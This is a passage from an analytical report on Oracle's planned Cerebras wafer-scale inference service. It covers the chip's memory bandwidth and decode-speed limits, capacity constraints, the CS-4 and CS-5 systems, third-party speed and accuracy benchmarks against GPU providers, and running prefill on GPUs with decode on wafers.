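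The Next Web has given a lower spending figure of $70 billion, possibly because it leaves out spending that customers will fund. If a customer pays Oracle in advance and Oracle uses the money to buy chips, the purchase counts as Oracle's capital spending, but Oracle doesn't have to find the cash itself. A total of $90 billion to $95 billion, less $20 billion to $25 billion from customers, would leave $70 billion. This explanation is a guess about what the two figures measure, and $90 billion to $95 billion is the safer figure for Oracle's stated target.

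Customers can also buy chips themselves and pay Oracle to house, power and connect them. The chips may never appear in Oracle's capital spending, though Oracle still has to provide the building and supporting equipment. Oracle's statement that customers are increasingly paying for chips could refer to either arrangement.

Both arrangements reduce how much Oracle has to borrow and how much it stands to lose if a chip goes out of date. But a customer that has paid for the hardware will expect to pay Oracle less to use it, and Oracle may have less freedom to rent it to anyone else.

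Oracle has good reason to accept that trade. Moadel (2026) warned in *Oracle Rises 5% as Google TPUs Come to Oracle Cloud* that the company was burning through cash at an alarming rate, even as its shares rose on the day of the chip announcements. The article's headline attributes the rise to the Google and Nvidia deals and doesn't mention Cerebras. Because several announcements came on the same day, the 5% rise reveals very little about how investors valued the Cerebras service.

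Oracle did not explain how it would finance any of the chips it announced that day, although it had an investor day planned for the same week. In the October announcements, the companies did not link the Cerebras machines to a particular financing arrangement.

If Oracle bought the machines with its own money before it had customers for them, the order would be good evidence that its managers expected demand, because Oracle would lose money if they were wrong. If an AI lab paid, the order would show that one well-informed customer wanted the machines, but it would be weaker evidence of Oracle's own confidence. The lab might also leave little capacity for the businesses and developers who were invited to use the service in the October announcement.

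## Why a wafer-sized chip can generate text quickly

Whoever pays for the Cerebras machines in Oracle's cloud will be paying for faster decode. The chip's published specifications are enough to calculate the maximum possible decode speed and explain why the actual speed is so much lower.

### The speed ceiling

Since decode has to read the weights again for every token, memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on its speed. For a user who has the machine to themselves, the ceiling is:

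tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research arm, uses a fuller version. It takes the longer of the reading time and the arithmetic time, then adds the time the machine spends waiting for its parts to exchange results. It also counts the KV cache among the bytes to read. Leaving out the waiting time makes little difference for a single GPU, which spends most of its time reading, but a huge difference for a wafer.

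### What is on the wafer

*Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the WSE-3 as a 12-by-7 grid of 84 identical blocks. About half of the silicon is SRAM and the rest is processing cores. Each of the 900,000 working cores has an average of about 49 kilobytes of SRAM right beside it. The chip's memory bandwidth is the total that all these small memories can deliver at once.

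Cerebras has long put that sum at 21 petabytes a second and lists 21.6 in its newer specifications. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also gives 21, but apparently takes it from the company's own specifications, so it doesn't independently confirm the number. The number is at least plausible, since it works out at 24 gigabytes a second per core, or 24 bytes per tick of a clock running at a billion ticks a second.

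Programs may fall far short of the stated bandwidth, though. In *WaferLLM* (2025), He, Huang and colleagues from the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research tested the previous chip, the WSE-2, which has almost the same stated bandwidth. They timed the basic operation of decode, multiplying a vector by a matrix, using a matrix with about 32,000 rows and columns. It took 2.03 microseconds (millionths of a second). At two bytes per entry, the matrix fills about 2.1 gigabytes, so the chip processed it at roughly 1 petabyte a second, or 5% of the stated bandwidth.

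That was still 606 times as fast as Nvidia's A100, a GPU of the same manufacturing generation. The ratio expected from the two chips' specifications was 7,000. He and colleagues attributed the shortfall to cores that couldn't fully overlap reading with arithmetic, underused cores at the edges, and the distance results had to travel across the wafer.

Cerebras's figure for arithmetic needs a larger correction. The company advertises 125 petaflops (125 million billion operations a second), but this assumes that most of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. Xie and colleagues calculate that the assumed proportion is seven in eight, and that the chip manages about 15.6 petaflops when there are no zeros to skip. They put a single Nvidia GB300 GPU at 15 petaflops, though with less precise 4-bit numbers. The wafer's great advantage is therefore in memory bandwidth, and its advantage is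 much smaller in prefill, which depends on arithmetic.

The wafer draws about 25 kilowatts, and a complete CS-3 up to 27, according to a Cerebras datasheet cited in Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). Each system needs 100 litres of cooling water a minute, which runs through fine channels in a copper plate pressed against the wafer. Silicon and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, and over 21.5 centimetres the mismatch could crack a conventional package. Cerebras therefore polishes the plate so the wafer can slide against it, and joins the wafer to the board with a flexible connector.

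Cooling the CS-3 could complicate Oracle's plans. Xie and colleagues report that water reaches the CS-3 at about 21°C, while Nvidia's large racks accept water as warm as 45°C. An operator can use outside air to cool water to 45°C for much of the year, but cooling it to 21°C usually requires chillers. The CS-3 also needs nearly three times as much water per kilowatt as Nvidia's racks. Oracle has been fitting out data centers mostly for Nvidia racks, so it may have to add pumps and chillers wherever it installs CS-3s.

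### How a flawed wafer still works

Manufacturing at this scale leaves about one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, according to Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), so a WSE-3 should have about 46. If defects fell at random and any one of them ruined the chip, the chance of a good wafer would be e^−46, or about one in 10^20. A chip the size of Nvidia's H100, at 814 square millimetres, would have no defects about 44% of the time.

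Both companies avoid this problem by building chips that work with some cores switched off. The H100 has 144 large cores, and Nvidia sells it with 132 active. Cerebras made its cores much smaller, about 0.05 square millimetres each, so that a defect disables very little silicon. By its estimate, 46 defects disable about 2 square millimetres of the wafer. A wafer of H100-sized chips would lose 361 square millimetres, because each defect disables a core of about 6 square millimetres.

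The WSE-3 physically has 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras uses 900,000. That leaves about 1,500 spares for each expected defect. Such a large surplus may be needed because defects can occur in clusters, and because Cerebras probably gives up some healthy cores near a defect to keep the connections around it regular.

Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras orders a custom set of masks, the stencils for printing a chip's wiring, for each batch of wafers to route data around the dead cores. This is expensive, but nearly every wafer is usable. The raw wafer costs only around $20,000, while Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and its companion server cost $450,000 a rack, much of it for power delivery and cooling.

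### A model that uses all its weights

To generate each token with the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, a chip has to read all 140 gigabytes of the model's 16-bit weights. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes a second, so it can generate at most 8,000 ÷ 140, or about 57, tokens a second.

An operator can generate text faster by splitting each layer among several GPUs, which read their shares at the same time. Davies and colleagues estimated how fast a similar 70-billion-parameter model would run on chips with half the B200's bandwidth. One user would get up to 486 tokens a second from eight chips and about 2,100 from 128. Sixteen times as many chips would give only about four times the speed, because the chips would have to stop repeatedly to combine their results.

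On Cerebras hardware, the 140 gigabytes take up at least four wafers. Each wafer reads its memory at up to 21 petabytes a second, which limits the speed to 21,000,000 ÷ 140, or 150,000 tokens a second. The other wafers don't raise this limit, because Cerebras gives each wafer a different set of layers. A token has to go through the first wafer's layers before the second can start, so only one wafer works on it at any moment.

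At 150,000 tokens a second, each token would take 6.7 microseconds. Real Cerebras machines reach a few thousand tokens a second at best, so each token takes hundreds of microseconds, and reading the weights takes very little of that time.

The wafer takes slightly longer to do the arithmetic than to read the weights. Each weight requires a multiplication and an addition, so each token takes 140 billion operations, or 9 microseconds at 15.6 petaflops.

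The cores spend far longer waiting for each other's results. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each one needs the finished output of the one before. Within a layer, the cores each compute part of a result and then combine the parts. Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer, each taking at least 0.8 microseconds on an idealised wafer. That figure seems reasonable for the WSE-3. Its 900,000 cores would form a square with about 950 on a side, and He and colleagues report that a message takes one clock cycle to reach the next core, so crossing the wafer takes close to a microsecond.

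Moving from one wafer to the next adds about 5 microseconds on a CS-3. The table includes four of these moves, counting the return to the first wafer to start the next token.

| One token of a 70-billion-parameter model on four WSE-3s | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic (reading the weights happens alongside it) | 9 microseconds |
| 240 exchanges across a wafer, at 0.8 microseconds | 192 microseconds |
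| Four passages between wafers, at 5 microseconds | 20 microseconds |
| Total | 221 microseconds |

This comes to about 4,500 tokens a second, or 3% of the bandwidth ceiling. This rough estimate is probably still too high, because it assumes the software adds no delay.

Experiments by He and colleagues support the idea that distance is the main constraint. When they spread an 8-billion-parameter model over more of the WSE-2's cores, decode slowed from about 2,700 tokens a second on a 420-by-420 grid to about 2,240 on a 660-by-660 one. The extra cores added bandwidth, but messages had to travel further. The researchers estimated 840 tokens a second for a 72-billion-parameter model by timing some of its layers and scaling up. Their software also left many cores idle, waiting for earlier layers, which cut the chip's utilization by a factor of five. Cerebras's own engineers have probably done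 better since.

### A model that uses few of its weights

Many newer models divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has about 120 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token, which take up 2.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. This raises the ceiling for one B200 from 57 tokens a second to about 3,200, or closer to 3,000 if some weights are stored at higher precision.

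The wafer's ceiling rises by the same factor, to about 8.4 million tokens a second, but this makes little practical difference because reading the weights was already a tiny part of the total time. The model has 36 layers, so under the same assumptions, exchanges across the wafer take about 86 microseconds per token. Its 60 gigabytes of weights need two wafers, which adds 10 microseconds, and the arithmetic takes less than one microsecond. The result is a little over 10,000 tokens a second.

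By these estimates, four wafers would be about 80 times as fast as one GPU on the dense model, but two wafers would be only about three times as fast on the sparse model. A sparse model removes most of the reading that slowed the GPU, while the wafer still needs time to run each layer.

The gap between actual products on this model is much wider. Cerebras (2026) announced in August that its new CS-4 ran gpt-oss-120B at more than 4,400 tokens a second, up to 30 times as fast as GPU services. That implies about 150 tokens a second for the slowest GPU service in the comparison, or 5% of a single GPU's theoretical speed. One reason is that GPU operators rarely dedicate a machine to one user.

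### How sharing lowers the cost

Suppose 32 people use the dense model on one GPU, which reads each weight once for all of them. If their conversations are short enough that we can ignore the KV caches, each person still gets about 57 tokens a second, and the GPU produces about 1,830 in total. At a hypothetical rent of $4 an hour, the cost per million tokens falls from about $19 with one user to about $0.60 with 32.

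This practice is called batching. According to *Minions* (2025), reading remains the bottleneck for most models and hardware until the batch exceeds about 100 requests. After that, the GPU's arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and each additional user slows everyone down.

Sparse models make sharing less effective at first, because different users need different experts. In each layer, gpt-oss-120B picks 4 of 128 experts for each token. If the picks for 64 users were random, a GPU would have to read about 87% of the experts at every step, or about 52 gigabytes instead of the 2.5 needed for a single user. Each user would get about 150 tokens a second, and the GPU would generate nearly 10,000 in total, only three times what it could in theory give a single user.

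A wafer gains less from sharing its reads, since it already reads faster than it can calculate. But it can still process other users' tokens when it would otherwise be idle. While one user's token is on the third wafer, other users' tokens can be on the first, second and fourth. Each user needs a KV cache, though, and the wafers have little space for those.

Davies and colleagues concluded that machines with conventional memory produce more tokens per dollar and per watt than machines that rely on SRAM. They work for Nvidia, which sells the conventional kind, but their reasoning is easy to follow. A chip with more memory can hold more users' caches, which spreads its cost over more people.

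*Inference economics of language models* (2025) reports that the fastest GPU service for Llama 3 70B in 2024 ran at about 150 tokens a second and charged 90 cents per million tokens. GPU operators had well exceeded the single-chip limit of 57 tokens a second while keeping the price low.

### The problem of capacity

The most serious objection to Cerebras's design is that large models don't fit on one wafer. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes, which fills 12 wafers. Two of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, could hold the same weights. Xie and colleagues suggest comparing one wafer with 16 GPUs, or about $1 million worth of Nvidia hardware. Those 16 GPUs would have roughly 100 times the wafer's memory.

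Long prompts make this worse. Davies and colleagues calculate that a single user with 64,000 tokens of context needs 15.75 gigabytes of KV cache on Llama 3 405B, more than a third of a wafer's memory. Newer models compress their caches, but agents send longer prompts. Xie and colleagues found a median length of about 96,000 tokens in a sample of about 432,000 requests from coding agents. Nearly half of the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026.

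Ma and Patterson (2026) argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that "SRAM-only solutions are insufficient" because language models outgrew on-chip memory, and Cerebras and its rival Groq both had to add external memory later. Ma and Patterson work at Google, which makes competing chips, but Cerebras's own product supports their point because each of its systems now comes with a server that holds 6 terabytes of ordinary memory for KV caches.

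External memory can't replace SRAM during decode, because the WSE-3 can exchange only 150 gigabytes a second with anything off the wafer. Loading the dense model's 140 gigabytes for every token would limit output to about one token a second. The weights therefore have to stay on the wafers, and a bigger model needs more wafers.

Cerebras would find it hard to widen that connection. The factory prints the same block of circuits 84 times across the wafer, and the blocks have to match for their wiring to join up. Adding connection circuits at the wafer's edge would mean adding them to every block, including those in the middle, where the circuits would be useless.

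Denser memory is unlikely to help much either. Cerebras's first wafer had 18 gigabytes of SRAM, its second had 40 and its third 44. Logic circuits have kept shrinking with each manufacturing generation, but SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. To fit more SRAM on a wafer, Cerebras will probably have to give up some cores.

Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs at least 20 wafers with a context of a million tokens, or about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. Forty would cost more than $20 million and draw about a megawatt. Cerebras can run very large models, and already serves one of OpenAI's. But a customer has to buy a lot of hardware before generating any text, which makes it hard for Oracle to start small with such a model.

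### Cerebras's reply

Cerebras's main response is that fast tokens are worth more, and there is some evidence for this. Xie and colleagues report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, charged six times its normal price for a mode that was supposed to run 2.5 times as fast. They also report that their own chip research firm, which isn't a typical customer, spent 80% of its AI budget on that mode in April 2026. At that premium, an operator could make money on tokens that cost several times as much to produce.

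The company also disputes that capacity is a weakness. Talpade (2026) writes in the Cerebras blog post *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that a wafer has 350 times the SRAM and 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of a typical GB300 GPU, which lets it fit more requests and more layers on the chip. The SRAM comparison leaves out the GPU's HBM, and with HBM included, the GPU has about 6.5 times as much memory as the wafer. The bandwidth figure matches the newer CS-4, while the CS-3 has about half that lead.

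Talpade argues more convincingly that Cerebras machines can serve more users if GPUs handle prefill, though storing each model's weights still takes the same number of wafers.

### What CS-4 and CS-5 change

The CS-4 uses a version of the same chip called the WSE-3 Turbo, which runs at about twice the clock speed. Cerebras began shipping it in the third quarter of 2026, and by November it was approaching full production, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

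| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | One | Three |
| SRAM | 44 GB | 132 GB (44 per wafer) |
| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s (43.2 per wafer) |
| Connection out of each wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | 2 microseconds by direct link |
| Power | Up to 27 kW | 125–135 kW (outside estimate) |

Cerebras attributes the higher speed to the extra memory bandwidth. The estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model suggests that the faster clock matters more than the bandwidth for a single user, because it also halves the time messages take to cross the wafer. If the arithmetic and the exchanges take half as long, and each passage between wafers is cut to 2 microseconds, the total falls from 221 microseconds to about 109. That fits the company's claim that the CS-4 is up to twice as fast.

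The CS-4's effect on running costs is less clear. Cerebras claims up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it measured this. Xie and colleagues expect a slight improvement at best, since power use has risen almost as much as speed. They think each wafer will cost about the same to build as before, so a customer might get twice the output for the same hardware spending. Outside estimates of power use also seem uncertain. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) infers about 54 kilowatts per wafer, in which case three wafers would use more power than the estimate for the whole rack.

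Capacity per wafer hasn't changed, so the trillion-parameter model still needs 12 wafers, which now fit in four racks. Faster links make it more practical to use many wafers. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* promises more than 1,000 tokens a second on models with over 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, such a model would fill 114 wafers. Passing a token through all of them would take about 230 microseconds, well within the 1,000 available for each token at 1,000 tokens a second. The links would therefore allow that speed, but the system would take up 38 racks and draw about 5 megawatts.

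Cerebras plans to preview the CS-5 in early summer 2027 and is aiming for up to 10,000 tokens a second per user, 24/7 Wall St. reports. The machine will fit the same rack design as the CS-4, according to ServeTheHome. Cerebras doesn't appear to have published its memory capacity, which matters most for large models. If Oracle opens its service in the first half of 2027, it will almost certainly use CS-3s or CS-4s. The shared rack design might let Oracle switch to the CS-5 later without rebuilding everything around the machines.

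### From a ceiling to a real speed

These calculations are useful for explaining why a wafer should be fast and for identifying impossible claims, but much less useful for predicting the speed a customer will get. The estimate of 4,500 tokens a second depends heavily on each exchange taking 0.8 microseconds. If each took twice as long, the speed would fall to about 2,400.

Speculative decoding can exceed the ceiling, which assumes one token for each run through the model. In this technique, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one run. If most of the predictions are right, the machine can produce several tokens each time it reads the weights. Both GPUs and wafers can do this, and the gain depends on how predictable the text is.

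Price is harder still to work out from specifications. It depends on how many users share the machines, how long their prompts are and how often the hardware sits idle. Oracle could run the same wafers very fast for a few users or more slowly for many, and the prices of the two services would be very different.

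## Speed tests and what they measure

Published speeds for a single user on Cerebras machines range from about 750 tokens a second to more than 4,400. Much of that spread comes from differences in model, prompt length, number of users sharing the machine and chip generation. A speed published without those details is of little use for judging what Oracle will sell.

### What the measures mean

**Output speed** is the number of tokens per second that one user receives once the response has begun. **Time to first token** is the wait before the response begins, which includes network delay, any queue and prefill. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so testers also report the time to the first token of the answer.

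The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures all of these by sending requests to public services, as a customer would. Its *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* gives readings from August 2026 for 10,000-token prompts, each the median of three days of requests. On Cerebras's cloud, the first token arrived after 0.49 seconds, the reasoning took 1.08 seconds and a 500-token answer took 0.27 seconds, for a total of 1.84 seconds.

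Baseten, a cloud company, returned its first token after 0.26 seconds. But it generated text at 184 tokens a second, so the full response took 13.87 seconds. If the model had skipped its reasoning and answered in fewer than about 47 tokens, Baseten would have finished first. An application that sorts emails into folders might need only a word or two, so it would gain nothing from Cerebras's faster text generation.

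**Total throughput** is the number of tokens a machine handles per second for all its users combined. It largely determines how many paying customers an operator can serve. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* lists 44,489 tokens a second for one Nvidia B200 when each user gets 50 tokens a second, prompts are about 8,000 tokens long and answers are about 1,000. AMD's MI355X, which Oracle also rents out, reached 38,497.

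These totals probably include the prompt tokens that the GPU processes. If so, only about a ninth of the B200's total, or 4,900 tokens a second, is new text, enough for roughly 100 users. The ranking does not include Cerebras machines, so it cannot be used for a direct comparison with a CS-3.

**Cost per million tokens** is the hourly cost of a machine divided by the millions of tokens it handles in that hour. SemiAnalysis puts it at 1.1 cents for the B200. Customers pay more because the operator also has to cover idle hours and make a profit. **Throughput per megawatt** is total throughput divided by electrical power, and it matters most to operators who can't get more electricity. Cerebras reports a fivefold improvement on this measure from moving prefill to GPUs.

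A machine can have high total throughput but low output speed for each user. *MLSYSIM* (2026) simulated a 180-billion-parameter model on a WSE-3 that had to fetch the weights from external memory. With one request, the WSE-3 produced a token every 300 milliseconds, 14 times slower than five of Nvidia's H100s. With about 41,700 requests at once, it produced 139,000 tokens a second in total, but each user got only 3.3 tokens a second.

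The simulation's estimate that matching this total would take about 15,000 H100s is far too high, because it assumes that each group of five GPUs serves one request at a time. The simulated link to external memory is also eight times as fast as the WSE-3's stated 150 gigabytes a second, possibly because of a mix-up between bits and bytes. Cerebras's inference service keeps the weights on the wafers, so the result is useful mainly to show how much the two measures can differ.

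### Cerebras's own figures

The speeds Cerebras reports are more reliable than its comparisons with GPU services. In March 2025, Cerebras reported over 2,200 tokens a second on Llama 3.3 70B, about half of the rough theoretical estimate for that model. It described this as 70 times faster than GPU services, which implies a GPU speed of about 31 tokens a second. But the fastest GPU service for Llama 3 70B had already reached about 150 tokens a second in 2024, which would make Cerebras about 15 times as fast.

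The gap was smaller still when Nvidia tuned its own machine for speed. In May 2025, Artificial Analysis measured 2,522 tokens a second for Cerebras on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, and 1,038 for a system with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Cerebras was 2.4 times as fast and announced the result as a victory over Nvidia.

The often-quoted Cerebras speed of 3,000 tokens a second dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B. Cerebras (2025) advertised "up to 3,000" and cited outside measurements of 3,045 by OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to competing providers, and 2,700 by Artificial Analysis, which also measured a 0.28-second wait for the first token.

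Cerebras charged 25 cents per million input tokens and 69 cents per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis (2025) found median prices of 15 and 69 cents across the providers it tracked, so at launch customers paid very little extra for Cerebras's speed.

Larger models run more slowly. Cerebras serves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second in a premium service called Ultrafast, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026). Cerebras also timed the service on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. The two runs used different models and agent software, so the sevenfold difference is weak evidence of the chip's speed.

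In these announcements, Cerebras doesn't give the prompt length or the number of simultaneous users. "Up to" suggests favourable conditions, such as a short prompt on a lightly used machine.

### What outside monitoring found

Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras at 1,851 tokens a second on gpt-oss-120B in August 2026, about a third less than a year earlier. It recorded 1,647 in a separate reading from the second half of 2026. The machines may be no slower. Artificial Analysis has changed its standard prompt to 10,000 tokens, which requires more attention computation at every step, and Cerebras may also be putting more users on each machine.

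Cerebras still had a large lead over the other public services. In August 2026, SambaNova reached 710 tokens a second, Groq 478 and Google 423. Groq makes its own SRAM-based chips and runs a cloud service on them.

Artificial Analysis has more recently measured the time and cost of a whole task from its Intelligence Index, a set of tests for language models. The table shows six of the 15 providers in the firm's *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, as of late November 2026.

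| Provider | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Seconds to first answer token | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.9 | $0.76 | 2.15 | 0.7% |
| SambaNova | 3.0 | $0.49 | 6.23 | 3.8% |
| Groq | 3.5 | $0.32 | 5.42 | 4.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 3.8 | $0.35 | 10.04 | 1.7% |
| Crusoe | 4.8 | $0.12 | 9.08 | 0.0% |
| CoreWeave | 10.5 | $0.07 | 18.31 | 12.8% |

Cerebras was the fastest and most expensive of the 15. Choosing it over Crusoe would cost a customer 64 cents more per task and save 3.9 minutes, or about $10 per hour saved. That is cheap if a programmer is waiting for the result, but a waste of money for a batch of documents that nobody will open until morning.

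The comparison with SambaNova matters more for Oracle's customers, because Oracle plans to offer SambaNova's chips too. Cerebras finished a task 2.1 minutes sooner than SambaNova and charged 27 cents more, or about $8 per hour saved. The prices Oracle sets could completely change that comparison.

### Nvidia's faster result

Cerebras no longer wins every speed test. Nvidia now also sells an SRAM-based machine, the Groq 3 LPX, which uses Groq's chip design and holds up to 256 chips in a rack. Artificial Analysis tested it on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that uses all its weights for every token. Nvidia reports a median of 3,431 tokens a second with 100,000-token prompts and 3,382 with 10,000-token prompts. Cerebras came second in the 100,000-token test, at 882 tokens a second, according to Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026).

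The test conditions favoured Nvidia. It set up the LPX in its own data center, while the chart in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* compares the result with those of public services. A public service has to share its machines among customers, and its operator may have accepted a lower speed to serve more of them.

The LPX may also be expensive to run at that speed. ServeTheHome reports that one rack can decode 11,000 tokens a second in total on this model. If that figure is for similar settings, a rack of up to 256 chips can serve only about three users at 3,400 tokens a second each.

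The result still matters for Oracle, because coding agents send prompts of around 100,000 tokens. Nvidia built the LPX to work alongside its Vera Rubin racks, which Oracle already rents out, so Oracle could add it without taking on another supplier. Nvidia named the cloud company Nebius as the first to adopt it. Customers may be able to rent an LPX elsewhere by the time Oracle opens its Cerebras service. Cerebras will need CS-4 or CS-5 results on long prompts to show that it has caught up.

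### Experiments by university researchers

Academic researchers have less to gain from a flattering result, but they have mostly tested older chips. He and colleagues found that the WSE-2 was 606 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 on a single matrix operation, but 38 times as fast at decoding when running complete language models. In the full-model test, the A100 ran vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

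The wafer's energy advantage also shrank, from 22 times on the single operation to 1.7 times on complete models. The researchers measured this in tokens per joule, which is equivalent to throughput per megawatt. If both results come from the same runs, the wafer used about 22 times as much power as the GPU to generate text 38 times as fast. The researchers blamed limits in Cerebras's hardware and software and in the design of current models, and expected the results to improve.

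They also wrote their own software for the wafer, including about 7,000 lines in Cerebras's programming language. Their routine for multiplying a vector by a matrix ran four to eight times as fast as the one Cerebras supplied. The experiment therefore independently confirms that a wafer can decode much faster than a GPU, but it did not test the software that Cerebras's customers use.

*Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), from the University of Southern California, also tested a wafer with the WSE-2's specifications. It plotted training speed against the amount of arithmetic the chip does for each byte it reads, so its results are less relevant to a service that only runs models. For the CS-3, Artificial Analysis's monitoring is better evidence than either experiment.

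### Whether the answers are as good

Two companies can serve the same model and get different results, which a customer who looked only at speed would miss. One may store the weights less precisely to save memory, cut off long answers, or mishandle the model's requests to other software.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) checks for such differences by running the same tests on each public service and on a reference copy of the model that the firm runs on Nvidia GPUs. A third of the score comes from 500 tasks in which the model must call other software correctly. Another third comes from 250 science questions, and the rest from 25 questions about texts of around 100,000 tokens. The firm repeats every test several times. A score of 100% means that the service matches the reference.

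Cerebras scored 92% on gpt-oss-120B. Scores for the 16 services tested ranged from 78.2% to 104%, and the testing firm judged that five were below the reference by more than chance would explain. Cerebras was probably one of the five, because it scored 8 points below the reference of 100%, and the margin of error across the index averaged about 4.3 points. Also, exactly five of the 15 providers in the November monitoring scored 93% or less.

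The wafer is not necessarily the cause. Google's service scored 78%, the lowest of the group, while SambaNova scored 99%. When it launched the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) traced many of the differences between services on this model to software and settings. Some services scored 22% on the software-calling tasks, compared with 37% for the reference, and some did much less reasoning than the reference at the same setting. Storing the weights in a compact 4-bit format did little harm to the other models Artificial Analysis examined.

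In August 2025, Cerebras tied for the best median score, 93.3%, when running this model on a mathematics exam, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. The same model scored 80% on Microsoft's cloud. But the exam doesn't test whether a service properly handles calls to other software, which agents make constantly. The newer index is therefore more relevant to a service that Oracle and Cerebras are promoting for agents.

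### What the speed is worth to an agent

An agent might make 20 calls to a model, write 1,500 tokens in each (30,000 altogether), and spend a total of 60 seconds using other software.

| Output speed | Writing | Using other software | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a second | 300 seconds | 60 seconds | 360 seconds |
| 2,000 tokens a second | 15 seconds | 60 seconds | 75 seconds |

The machine generates text 20 times faster, but the task finishes only 4.8 times faster. Even if text generation were instant, the agent would still spend 60 seconds on the other software, so no chip could speed up this task more than sixfold.

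Time to first token reduces the benefit a little more. If each call waits half a second for its first token on both machines, the totals rise to 370 and 85 seconds, and the advantage falls to about 4.4 times. Longer prompts would increase that wait.

Cerebras has published a real result of this kind. On GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as writing reports and building financial models, Er reports that the Ultrafast service finished 5.6 times faster than OpenAI's ordinary service. This is a much fairer comparison than the one with Claude, because both services used the same model, reasoning setting and agent software.

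If the faster service saved time only on calls to the model, a 5.6-fold gain means those calls took up at least 82% of the tasks' original time (1 − 1/5.6).

### From Cerebras's cloud to Oracle's

Output speed should differ less between Cerebras's cloud and Oracle's than any other measure. Decode happens inside the Cerebras machines, so the same model on the same hardware, with the same number of users, should run at nearly the same speed in either company's data center. When an earlier partner, G42's cloud business Core42, began selling gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras hardware in August 2025, Cerebras (2025) advertised the same 3,000 tokens a second and the same prices as on its own cloud.

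That was an advertised speed, though, and customers may have seen less. According to *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026), Gimlet, another cloud company adding Cerebras machines, also describes its 3,000 tokens a second as a goal.

Oracle's choices could make a large difference even on identical machines. In August 2026, the cloud company DeepInfra offered two versions of gpt-oss-120B. One ran at 45 tokens a second and scored 97% for accuracy, while the other ran at 180 and scored 84%. Oracle will have to make similar choices about how many users share a wafer, how long their prompts can be and how much each pays.

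Tests on Cerebras's cloud are a poor guide to Oracle's time to first token, which will depend on Oracle's network, its queues and whether GPUs handle prefill. The tests are even less useful for predicting reliability, because Cerebras's low failure rate reflects its spare capacity, and Oracle could have too few machines at first or hardly any customers. If Oracle installs CS-4s, results from CS-3s will probably understate its output speed.

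If Oracle offers an open model such as gpt-oss-120B, outside testers could measure its speed and compare its answers with those of a reference copy within days of the launch, so customers wouldn't have to rely on such predictions for long. If Oracle offers only closed models, testers could still measure the speed, but they would have no weights to run for comparison.

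## Running prefill on GPUs and decode on Cerebras machines

Oracle could use its Cerebras machines to handle whole requests, as Cerebras's own cloud has done for most of its history, or only to generate the answers while GPUs process the prompts. The second approach, called disaggregated inference, could let each Cerebras machine serve several times as many users, but it also makes the service harder to run.

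### From prompt to answer

When a user sends a long report and a question, a scheduler (software that tracks how busy each machine is) passes the request to a group of GPUs. The GPUs run prefill, which produces the KV cache and usually the first token of the answer. The cache then crosses the network to a group of Cerebras machines, which load it into their SRAM and generate the remaining tokens.

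The GPUs and the Cerebras machines each need a full copy of the model's weights, so splitting the work between them doesn't reduce the number of wafers needed to hold the model.

Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic, and wafers offer no advantage there for the power they use. Nvidia's 72-GPU GB300 NVL72 rack draws about 135 kilowatts, according to vendor figures collected by Voltgrid News. Five CS-3s draw the same amount. The peak speeds that Xie and colleagues gave for each chip work out to about 1,080 petaflops for the rack and 78 for the five wafers. The GPU figure assumes less precise 4-bit numbers, so the real gap is much smaller, but the rack is probably still faster.

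In decode, the CS-3s have the advantage. Five of them have a combined memory bandwidth of about 105,000 terabytes a second, while the rack can read its memory at up to 576 terabytes a second. An operator that uses wafers for prefill ties up very expensive memory bandwidth on work that barely needs it.

### What DistServe tested

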